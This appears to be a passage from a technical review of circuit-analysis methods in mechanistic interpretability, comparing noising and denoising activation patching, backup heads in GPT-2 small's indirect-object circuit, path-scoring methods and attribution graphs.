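Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if later components fully make up for its removal. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. The direct path effect measures how much the head's output adds to the score when the outputs of all later heads are fixed at their values on the reference prompt. The total effect measures what the model loses without the head, so it is the relevant measure for pruning the head or disabling it to stop a behaviour.

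The direct effect is the head's contribution in the intact model only in the backup case. In the backup network above, $x$ produces the whole output, and the total effect is zero only because another unit becomes active when $x$ is removed. In the erasure network, the cancellation happens in the intact run, so the total effect of zero correctly describes what $x$ achieves. The direct effect there describes only the first step, before the cancellation.

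Both mechanisms affect the name movers, so it is useful to measure the suppression separately. Path patching with a name mover as the sender and the query of head 10.7 as the receiver measures the suppression that the name mover causes on a normal prompt. This suppression is part of the name mover's net contribution. Much of the remaining compensation comes from heads that do more when the name mover is removed.

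Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair does limited harm to the search for a circuit's heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and stand out even if later components mask much of their effect. Backup heads are harder to find. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the backups' small noising effects to a negative interaction with the rest of the model, and Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in any single-head measurement on the intact model. A path patching sweep has the same limitation, because a head that writes nothing on either prompt has no effect to measure.

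Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much removing it matters after the name movers are gone, minus how much it matters while they are present. Ranking heads by this score placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence is weaker outside IOI, where the average rank correlation between the score and the measured repair was only 0.12 over twelve tests on four kinds of head.

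The method also requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first. Even after including the backup heads in their circuit, Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets that produced such gaps usually included heads from several of the circuit's classes.

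## The same heads patched in both directions

The knockouts in the last section start from a clean prompt and corrupt part of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on the IOI task, giving GPT-2 small a corrupted prompt and restoring one head at a time. They tested all 144 heads in both directions on the same 1,000 pairs of prompts, each an IOI prompt and a p_ABC prompt from the same template. Both experiments use the same heads, prompts and score, so any gap between the noising and denoising effects must come from whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt.

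These effects come from activation patching, so each one combines all the routes from a head to the logits. When a head has opposite effects along different routes, as heads 0.1 and 3.0 do through keys and values, activation patching shows only the net effect.

The table gives the results for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. A positive effect means that the head supports the correct name. Ranks run from 1, the most helpful of the 144 heads, to 144, the most harmful.

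| Group | Head | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.9 | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| | 9.6 | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| | 10.0 | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| Backup name movers | 10.10 | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| | 10.6 | 0.309 (5) | 0.177 (15) | −0.132 |
| | 10.1 | 0.257 (6) | 0.110 (21) | −0.146 |
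| | 9.7 | 0.154 (9) | 0.336 (11) | 0.181 |
| | 10.2 | 0.126 (11) | 0.052 (29) | −0.074 |
| | 9.0 | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| | 11.9 | 0.030 (16) | 0.045 (33) | 0.015 |
| | 11.2 | −0.361 (142) | −0.359 (141) | 0.002 |
| Negative name movers | 11.10 | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | 0.021 |
| | 10.7 | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |
| S-inhibition | 8.10 | 0.254 (7) | 0.960 (4) | 0.706 |
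| | 7.9 | 0.197 (8) | 0.991 (3) | 0.794 |
| | 7.3 | 0.127 (10) | 0.505 (6) | 0.378 |
| | 8.6 | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| Duplicate-token | 3.0 | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| | 0.10 | −0.012 (129) | 0.172 (16) | 0.184 |
| | 0.1 | −0.142 (139) | 0.181 (14) | 0.322 |
| Induction | 5.5 | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| | 5.9 | 0.006 (32) | 0.380 (9) | 0.374 |
| | 6.9 | 0.001 (52) | 0.443 (8) | 0.442 |
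| | 5.8 | 0.001 (59) | 0.106 (22) | 0.106 |
| Previous-token | 4.11 | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| | 2.2 | −0.008 (123) | 0.059 (26) | 0.067 |

### Heads that write names

Restoring head 9.9 on a corrupted prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it on a clean prompt lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The estimated effect of head 9.6 changes sign between the two directions, because restoring it on a corrupted prompt raises the logit difference and corrupting it on a clean prompt also raises it, by 0.473.

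Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern backup compensation, since a name mover contributes less when the rest of the circuit is working. But the corrupted prompt also disables the heads that counteract the name movers. Head 10.7 suppresses a word by attending to an earlier occurrence of it, and a p_ABC prompt contains no "Mary" to attend to. The restored output of 9.9 therefore probably reaches the logits with almost no suppression. This fits the projection in the TransformerLens tutorial, which put 9.9's own contribution at 2.99.

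The interactions are also smaller for heads nearer the end of the network. They are −2.281 and −1.558 for the name movers in layer 9, which have two attention layers after them, and −0.443 for 10.0, which has one. For the three circuit heads in layer 11, which have none, they are at most 0.021. Later attention heads thus seem to produce most of the interaction, while the last MLP and the normalisation add little. If so, path patching from 9.9 to the logits, which freezes the later heads, should give similar results in both directions, but nobody has published that comparison.

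The two negative name movers lower the logit difference in both patching directions. Head 10.7 has a somewhat smaller effect on the clean prompt, where head 11.10 can provide part of the suppression when 10.7 is corrupted.

### Heads that steer attention

Induction head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern. Restoring it adds 0.020, but corrupting it subtracts 1.082, the second-largest drop of any head. The other induction heads, the duplicate-token heads, the previous-token heads and the S-inhibition heads all have larger noising than denoising effects.

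Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that a p_ABC prompt has no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect. This explains why these heads' outputs differ between the two prompts, but not why restoring the outputs has so little effect, since a restored output already carries the result of the detection.

The heads may be working normally and still have a denoising effect of zero. The restored signal steers the name movers away from one position in the sentence and towards another. In a p_ABC prompt, the names in those positions might be Tom and Alice, so the name movers would copy "Alice" instead of "Tom". The score would not measure this change because it compares only "Mary" and "John". Scoring "Alice" against "Tom" in the same patched runs would test this explanation.

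More generally, denoising can miss heads that act early in a chain. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the score of "Prize" if it receives both words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves the neuron without "Peace", whereas the neuron's restored output already reflects both words.

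The results for the same circuit change again when a researcher patches paths. Denoising two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the answer. To preserve the answer while corrupting everything else, the researcher must also keep the path from the head to the neuron clean.

### What each ranking leaves out

The published circuit has 26 heads. If a researcher kept the 26 highest-ranked heads under each method, noising would recover 19 of the circuit's heads, missing name mover 9.6, four backup heads and both negative name movers. Denoising would recover only 14, missing S-inhibition head 8.6 and every duplicate-token, induction and previous-token head except 5.5.

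The two lists together contain 23 of the 26 heads. The other three, 10.7, 11.2 and 11.10, have clearly negative effects in both directions, so they rank at the bottom by signed effect but would rank near the top by absolute size.

This supports searching in both directions, as Chen and colleagues do for edges. They compared circuits found by a combined search with circuits of the same size found by noising alone, using GPT-2 small on IOI and two other tasks. Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage, which suggests that they included more of the redundant routes. But the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour, so a researcher who checks only that would see no benefit.

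### Patching groups of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then corrupted whole groups of heads on the clean prompt:

| Heads corrupted | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| the 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| the other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The losses from corrupting the two groups separately sum to 6.19, so their cross-interaction is −2.52 before rounding.

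Corrupting the other 118 heads therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. If the full model starts near its usual 3.56, corrupting the circuit takes the logit difference to about −1.2, so the subject, "John", gets a higher logit than "Mary". The other heads still receive a prompt in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, which may be why they push the output towards "John". Corrupting them too removes this effect and brings the logit difference close to zero.

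The loss of 1.44 also measures how well the circuit performs alone. It is about 40% of 3.56, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a loss of 13% when they replaced the rest of the model with averages. The 13% figure compares two averages over prompts, so errors on different prompts can cancel, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out.

### Which heads interact with which

The first table shows each head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole. To find out which components are responsible, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted heads jointly.

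Corrupting the three name movers makes only one of the four backup heads that behave most like them matter noticeably more. Head 10.6 gains 0.10, while the cross-interactions of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 with the name movers are all below 0.02 in size. The backup heads' negative interactions might suggest that they stand in for the name movers, but then each backup should matter more when the name movers are corrupted.

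Head 10.2 shows the clearest response, with its noising effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24).

These results are compatible with the sweep in which Wang and colleagues found the backups. That sweep froze later heads to measure direct effects, and it replaced the name movers' outputs with averages. In this experiment, later heads can respond, and the corrupted name movers may write a third name. A backup head could write more strongly towards "Mary" after the knockout and still have the same total effect, if later components offset the increase.

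The S-inhibition heads have negative cross-interactions with all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, as we would expect from a chain. The largest, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5.

The S-inhibition heads have only positive cross-interactions with the two negative name movers. Corrupting head 8.6 halves the harm that each negative name mover does, from −1.25 to −0.62 for 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for 11.10. A plausible reason is that the name movers then write "Mary" less strongly, which leaves less to suppress.

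Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions with the rest of the model, but their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The sign of a single head's interaction with the rest of the model is therefore not enough to identify its role.

### The counterfactual prompt is part of the quantity

The rank correlation between the noising and denoising effects across all 144 heads is 0.509 with p_ABC prompts and 0.919 with swapped names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation falls to 0.15 on the IOI task.

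These correlations need some caution because tiny changes in effect can reorder most of the heads. With p_ABC prompts, 105 of the 144 heads, those ranked 19th to 123rd by denoising, have effects between 0.020 and −0.008. The large shifts among the circuit heads are stronger evidence that the patching direction matters.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the agreement under swapped names to the similarity of the prompts, since similar prompts change the activations less, which limits how large an interaction can be. To support this, they gradually moved the patched activation of six heads from its clean value to its counterfactual value, and the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

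But swapping names would produce agreement even if every head interacted strongly. Let $x$ be an IOI prompt and $x'$ its swapped partner. The correct answer to one is the wrong answer to the other, so exchanging their roles reverses the sign of the score. The interaction formula is otherwise the same in both orders, which gives

$$\text{INT}(x', x) = -\,\text{INT}(x, x').$$

For example, if a head has a noising effect of 3 and a denoising effect of 1 on the pair in one order, it has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 3 in the other. Both effects average 2 across the two orders. When the orders are equally likely, as with random names, the interactions cancel in expectation for every head. A small average interaction under swapped names therefore isn't evidence that the heads work independently. To test that, researchers would need to look at individual pairs.

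The choice of prompt also determines which information the experiment can trace. The table compares four counterfactuals for a clean prompt with the names "Mary and John … John".

| Counterfactual | Correct answer | Place of the subject's first mention | Does a name repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | changes | same | yes |
| Mary and John … Mary | changes | changes | yes |
| John and Mary … John | same | changes | yes |
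| Alice and Tom … Sarah | none | none | no |

Swapping the names throughout, as in the first row, leaves the subject's first mention in the same position. The induction heads' outputs encode that position and hardly any information about the name, so they should barely change. This would explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues find all four induction heads outside the top 26 for noising with swapped names. With p_ABC prompts, head 5.5 ranks second.

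Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the subject, as in the second row. That does move the position, and they detected one of the two main induction heads with denoising. So denoising misses induction heads with p_ABC prompts, but not with every kind of prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a circuit with small changes, because these show what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a circuit with prompts that vary everything it is supposed to use.

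The full results of Wang and colleagues' test of the S-inhibition heads show how far the counterfactual alone can change an effect. The logit difference depends on which of six sets of prompts supplies the heads' outputs:

| Name information | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effect of the S-inhibition heads has a definite value only for a stated counterfactual. Patching these heads lowers the metric by between 1.10 and 6.71, depending on which counterfactual is used. The effects of the two kinds of information are nearly additive. Reversing the position lowers the metric by 4.54 and reversing the name lowers it by 1.78, which sum to 6.32, compared with 6.71 for reversing both.

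### Is only denoising pure?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and describe the noising effect as this pure effect plus an interaction. On their account, the noising effect is therefore larger or smaller than what a component contributes by itself.

The description depends on which prompt serves as the reference. They prove that denoising is a path-specific effect in which the routes around the component keep their corrupted values. We can exchange the two prompts in the proof without changing any other step. The routes around the component then keep their clean values, and the path-specific effect is

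$$Y(\text{clean}, M(\text{corrupted})) - Y(\text{clean}),$$

which is the noising effect with its sign reversed. Noising is therefore just as pure, for the change from clean to corrupted. We could equally describe denoising as the noising effect minus the interaction. The interaction itself has the same value either way, so it measures the disagreement between two exact answers and does not contaminate one of them.

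The choice between them depends on the question. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The relevant figure is 0.294 for what GPT-2 loses on real IOI sentences without 9.9, and 2.575 for whether the output of 9.9 can produce the answer almost unaided.

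### Interaction without a recanting witness

Vaidyanathan and colleagues motivate their search for interactions by pointing out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component.

But a recanting witness and an interaction are separate problems. Avin and colleagues showed that a recanting witness limits what experiments can identify. Whether two routes interact depends on the function that combines them.

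Interactions and recanting witnesses can each occur without the other. The earlier example with $M = 4X$ and $Y = 2M + 3X + MX$ has an interaction of 4 but no recanting witness, because $M$ is the only intermediate variable and has a single route to $Y$. A linear network with skip connections can have many recanting witnesses but no interactions.

The compiled Tracr models come close to this second case. They have a residual stream like any other transformer, yet most of them show no interactions. In the 30 that do, the interaction is still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changes the output. An interaction can arise only if a later operation uses the component's output together with something else that the corruption changes, for instance by comparing two counts.

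A bypass is therefore necessary for an interaction but not sufficient. It lets the rest of the model carry a different input than the component does, but a nonlinear function must then combine the two.

### Variation between prompts

The effects above are averages. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the exceptions are heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10. Head 9.9, for example, has an average effect of 2.575 with an interval of ±0.073, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2.

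The ratio of standard deviation to average exaggerates the problem for heads whose average is near zero. Head 5.5 has an average denoising effect of 0.020 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. The standard deviation is thirteen times the average, but it is still small compared with the total effect. For noising, judging from the intervals, the standard deviation exceeds the average for about 15 of the 26 heads.

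The averages are still precise with 1,000 pairs. With 200, close to the minimum in the original path patching sweeps, the intervals would be 2.2 times as wide. The noising effect of 9.9 would then be uncertain by about ±0.08, making its rank relative to 9.7 and 10.0 unclear.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the same kind of variation for single edges. They computed the exact noising effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, for the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation was often close to half the average effect. When they used a faster approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

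They conclude that an edge's importance is a random variable, not a fixed property. This is right for single prompts, but it does not make the average hard to estimate. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average. Choosing edges by a cut-off is harder, because small errors can move edges with similar scores across it.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original prompts and repeated a gradient-based search on each. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. On IOI, the average overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B.

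Newly generated IOI datasets gave a higher overlap in GPT-2 small, 0.88. This is surprising, since fresh samples of the same size should vary about as much as resampled ones. Unless the datasets differed in size or some other respect, the resampling figure of 0.67 may overstate the instability. Both figures also include error from the gradient approximation, which exact path patching avoids.

Some edges appear in the circuit under almost any choice of method. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task by varying the resampling, the type of patch, the estimator and the selection rule. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and only seven in more than 80% of them. The edge from MLP 10 to the logits was the most frequent, at 91.5%. MLP 10 also had the largest direct effect of the three MLPs that Hanna and colleagues compared by route.

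Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They also recommend varying the counterfactual. When they corrupted prompts with random noise of different strengths, the search selected different edges, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

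## Scoring whole paths

The circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared are sets of edges, and most automated searches score edges one at a time. ACDC, a program Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards through the network from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from a counterfactual run, recomputes everything downstream, and deletes the edge if the output barely changes.

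An edge score of this kind combines every path that uses the edge. For example, GPT-2 small has an edge from induction head 5.5 to S-inhibition head 8.6. If each layer offers 26 routes, as counted in the first section, a signal can reach 5.5 in 26⁵ ways and travel from 8.6 to the output in 2 × 26³ ways, so the edge lies on about 418 billion paths.

Two connected edges can both affect the output even though no signal travels along the path they form. Suppose component B copies one number from A and another from E. C reads only the number from E, and D reads only the number from A. Patching A → B changes the output through D, and patching B → C changes it because C loses the number from E. An edge search would keep both edges, so its diagram would contain the path A → B → C even though that path carries no signal.

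### Sending a change along one path

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths from the token embeddings to the logits. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, calculates how a change at the start of a path alters the output of each component along it. For a path $a \to b \to c \to \text{logits}$, let $x_b$ be the ordinary input to $b$ on the clean prompt and $f_b$ the function that $b$ computes. With $x'_a$ for the counterfactual input to $a$, the changes are

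$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a),$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b),$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c).$$

Adding the last change to the clean final residual state gives the patched logits. A second version of the method removes the path instead of patching it, so the first change is $-f_a(x_a)$.

Because $x_b$ and $x_c$ come from the clean run, all other paths keep their clean signals. The counterfactual version therefore gives the path-specific effect of a single path, as Treeify does with one path selected. In the two-layer network from the first section, the input changes by 1, the output of $f_0$ by 2 and the output of $f_1$ by 10, which matches the earlier result. The recursion takes less compute than a full forward pass because only the components on the path run again.

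There are still too many paths to score them all, so the search starts at the logits and extends each path backwards one component at a time, dropping any partial path that scores below a threshold. Brunello and colleagues considered searching forwards from the embeddings, but the exact effect of an unfinished path would then include every possible continuation and require a full forward pass. A gradient approximation took less compute but performed poorly in the early layers, where a forward search begins.

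With a threshold of 0.0001, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the difference to the large number of possible edges. Another likely reason is that an edge between two heads in the published circuit includes every route through the MLPs between them. If the search scores those routes separately, each may fall below the threshold. Both percentages measure how much of the known circuit the search found, not whether it also selected many irrelevant components.

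Brunello and colleagues also submitted their circuits to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark's circuit performance ratio is roughly the share of the full model's performance that a method's circuits recover, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuits omit components that make the correct answer less likely, such as the negative name movers.

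| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating Path Effects, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Isolating Path Effects, removal | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Edge patching, counterfactual | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On GPT-2 small, path scores did almost as well as edge patching, but on Qwen-2.5 they did only slightly better than random scores on the IOI task. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges for a model with many more layers. The search would find more with a lower threshold, but the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

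### Two assumptions behind the path search

The search relies on the assumption that a full path contributes at most as much as the partial path it extends. But a partial path is scored using the whole change in its first component's output, which combines all upstream effects. Suppose one upstream path contributes 5 through that component and another contributes −4. The partial path then has an effect of 1, so a search with a threshold of 2 discards it, along with both strong paths. Brunello and colleagues base this assumption on the observation that longer paths tend to have less influence. This may hold on average, but upstream effects can still cancel.

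The second assumption concerns the benchmark, which requires a score for each edge. Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by summing the scores of the paths they had found through it. In the earlier toy network, where $d = a + b - c$ and $c = ab$, this rule gives the edge from $c$ to $d$ a score of −2, but patching the edge itself has an effect of only −1 because the two paths through it interact.

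The scoring formula adds another distortion. For counterfactual patching, it averages the relative rise in the counterfactual answer's probability and the relative fall in the original answer's. If each of two paths doubles a small probability and the two together quadruple it, each path's relative rise is 1, but their joint relative rise is 3. The sum also leaves out any path that the search discarded, so an edge can score low because its influence is spread over many weak paths.

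Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, handle the interaction between paths by giving it a component of its own. They split an MLP's output into a part for the attention input, a part for the residual input, and a compensation term that makes up the difference:

$$\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x) + x) = \text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x)) + \text{mlp}(x) + \text{Cps}(x).$$

If the MLP squared its input and the two inputs were 2 and 3, the parts would be 4 and 9, and the compensation term would be 12. This term is the interaction between the two inputs, and it belongs to neither path.

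They run ACDC on small batches of text and score each path by how often it appears in the resulting circuits but not in the circuits for altered texts that lack the skill under study. This score doesn't measure the path's effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, removing the few hundred paths they assigned to a skill such as induction changed the predicted token on almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. But ACDC still selects the edges, so a route like A → B → C above could count as a path.

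### Adding up gradients

Liu and colleagues obtain path scores that sum exactly to the total effect by replacing one large change of input with many small ones. Their method, Complete Path Contribution, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. At the point $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. If $A^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of neuron $i_l$ in layer $l$, the contribution of the path through neurons $i_0, i_1, \dots, i_L$ is

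$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Each factor measures how strongly one neuron on the path responds to the one before it. By the chain rule, the sum of these products over all paths is the derivative of the output with respect to $\alpha$. Integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives the change in the output, so the path scores sum to the total effect.

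When both inputs of the toy network go from 0 to 1, the derivative of $c$ with respect to $a$ is $b = \alpha$, and the derivative of $d$ with respect to $c$ is −1. The path $a \to c \to d$ therefore scores $\int_0^1 -\alpha\,d\alpha = -1/2$, which is also its Shapley value.

The two scores agree in any network whose output is multilinear in the paths' separate copies of the input, but can differ in others. For example, if two paths $A$ and $B$ go from 0 to 1 and the output is $A^2B$, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, but the gradient method gives 2/3 to $A$ and 1/3 to $B$. Both sets of scores sum to the total effect of 1, even though they differ for each path.

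Lu and colleagues had already used this formula in 2020, under the name influence paths, to study grammatical agreement in language models. Liu and colleagues add a proof that the scores of all paths through an edge or neuron sum to its own contribution. The step from path scores to edge scores is therefore exact, whereas in Isolating Path Effects it can double-count interactions.

### Cancellation in a digit classifier

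Liu and colleagues used the method to explain why some neurons are active but contribute little to the output. In a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, they picked a first-layer neuron that often fires on images of the digit 3 but has almost no net effect on the score for 3. Its downstream paths could all be weak, or they could be strong and cancel. The path scores supported cancellation, because large positive and negative contributions almost offset each other. The totals were similar in size to those for the digits 8 and 9, where the neuron's net effect was clearly negative or positive.

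Replacing the black baseline image with a grey, white or average one changed the positive and negative totals little, and the strongest paths stayed mostly the same.

Less than 0.1% of the network's paths account for half of the output change, compared with about 1% of the edges or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparsest at the level of paths. Paths give a sparser description by proportion, but not a shorter one, because the network has about 1.6 billion of them. A share of 0.1% is still 1.6 million paths, while 10% of a layer is only 13 neurons.

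The experiment also suggests that searches that build paths from strong parts can miss strong paths. To find all the strongest paths by repeatedly extending the most important edges, Liu and colleagues had to list about 100 times as many paths as they were looking for. Starting from the most important neurons raised that to about 10,000 times. Isolating Path Effects scores partial paths instead of single edges or neurons, but it could have the same problem.

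### Gradients compared with patching

Liu and colleagues compared their scores with path patching on the 100 strongest paths from the same neuron, using the black image as the counterfactual input. They patched each path in 3,001 contexts, which differed in how many of the layer's other neurons had their baseline values. The gradient score closely matched the patching effect, and the gap between them was much smaller than many of the differences between contexts.

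They then patched all the positive paths, all the negative paths, and all 16,384 paths together, for every combination of digit shown and digit scored. The effects closely matched the sums of the path scores, so in this network the scores predict the effect of patching many paths at once. This isn't guaranteed in other networks, since a path's patching effect can differ from its score in the toy network.

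Liu and colleagues argue that gradients have an advantage over patching because a patch makes one large change that can push the network outside its normal range. However, the points between the baseline and the input can also be unnatural. No text corresponds to the point halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "Alice", whereas a partly darkened digit is still a plausible image.

### How far the gradient method scales

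Finding the strongest paths among billions is hard, even though computing one path's score is easy. Liu and colleagues build paths one neuron at a time and calculate an upper limit on the score of every possible completion. They always extend the unfinished path with the highest limit. Once a complete path's score exceeds all the remaining limits, no undiscovered path can be stronger. The threshold search in Isolating Path Effects lacks this guarantee because a partial path's net effect is not an upper limit on the scores of its completions.

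In a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, the algorithm found the 100,000 strongest of about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. Memory use peaked at 80 GB, more than twice what the laptop had. The running time has no known worst-case limit, so it could grow much faster in deeper networks.

Liu and colleagues calculate that storing the derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 TB. That figure matches a full context of 1,024 tokens, each with a residual vector of 768 numbers. A 15-token IOI prompt would need only about 0.5 GB per pair, so memory is less of an obstacle on short prompts, though the number of paths would still be enormous.

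They applied the scores to attention heads in a vision transformer that classifies images. They chose two blocks and separated the paths that use a head in both from the paths that bypass the heads in one or both. The paths through two heads contributed little on net, partly because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. The patterns of cancellation also changed in strength, and sometimes in sign, between images of the same object. An average over prompts could hide similar variation in a language model.

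### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes effects add up by changing the model instead of integrating over inputs. The paper studies an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaces MLP neurons, which often respond to many unrelated things, with learned units called features. Features are active on few tokens and often have a recognisable meaning, such as a number ending in 6. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

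The features are an imperfect substitute. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's in only half of the test cases. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections:

- They add back the part of each MLP output that the features fail to reconstruct, as a constant error term.
- They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at their values from the ordinary run.

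The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation threshold.

The result is an attribution graph, with tokens, active features, error terms and output logits as nodes. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

The factor $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$. At each layer, a route either continues along the residual stream unchanged or passes through a head, which multiplies the signal by a frozen attention weight and the head's value and output matrices. The weights of all edges into a feature sum to its input, so each edge's weight is its share of that input.

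An edge's weight can still differ from its patching effect, because removing an input can push a feature below its threshold. Suppose a feature passes on its input only if the input exceeds 1, and two edges supply 0.8 and 0.7. The feature's value is 1.5, which is the sum of the edge weights. But removing either edge switches the feature off, so each has a noising effect of 1.5. The weights don't capture this interaction because the graph describes only the state in which both edges are present.

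### Summing over path lengths

To rank nodes by their influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues sum over paths of every length. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled weights, $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-edge paths, $A^3$ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. Total influence is

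$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no cycles. For example, if a logit gets 40% of its input directly from a token and 60% from a feature, and the feature gets half its input from the same token, the token's influence on the logit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Taking absolute values removes all information about cancellation. Suppose one token fully determines two features, which add 3 to a logit and subtract 3 from it. The token's net contribution is zero, but if the logit has no other inputs, the token's influence is 1, the highest possible value. The matrix is useful for deciding which nodes to keep, but it doesn't give signed path effects. With the default settings, this pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

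Error terms limit how far back a path can go, since they have no incoming edges. In a graph for a sentence from a patent text, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and 39% began at error terms. The problem was far worse for a disguised request for malware, written in mixed upper and lower case. Almost all the nodes on the mixed-case tokens were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

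A path in the graph may also be absent from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. Features that write to several layers reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer.

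### Checking the graphs by intervention

Because the graph describes a substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded the change in later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a test of specific routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, its attribution graph contains one route for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the claim that the two routes are largely separate.

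Part of the agreement is automatic. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature almost has to change the features it feeds directly, because the graph's weights for those connections come from the same linear calculation. The experiment mainly tests whether the change continues through the next feature and reaches the output as predicted.

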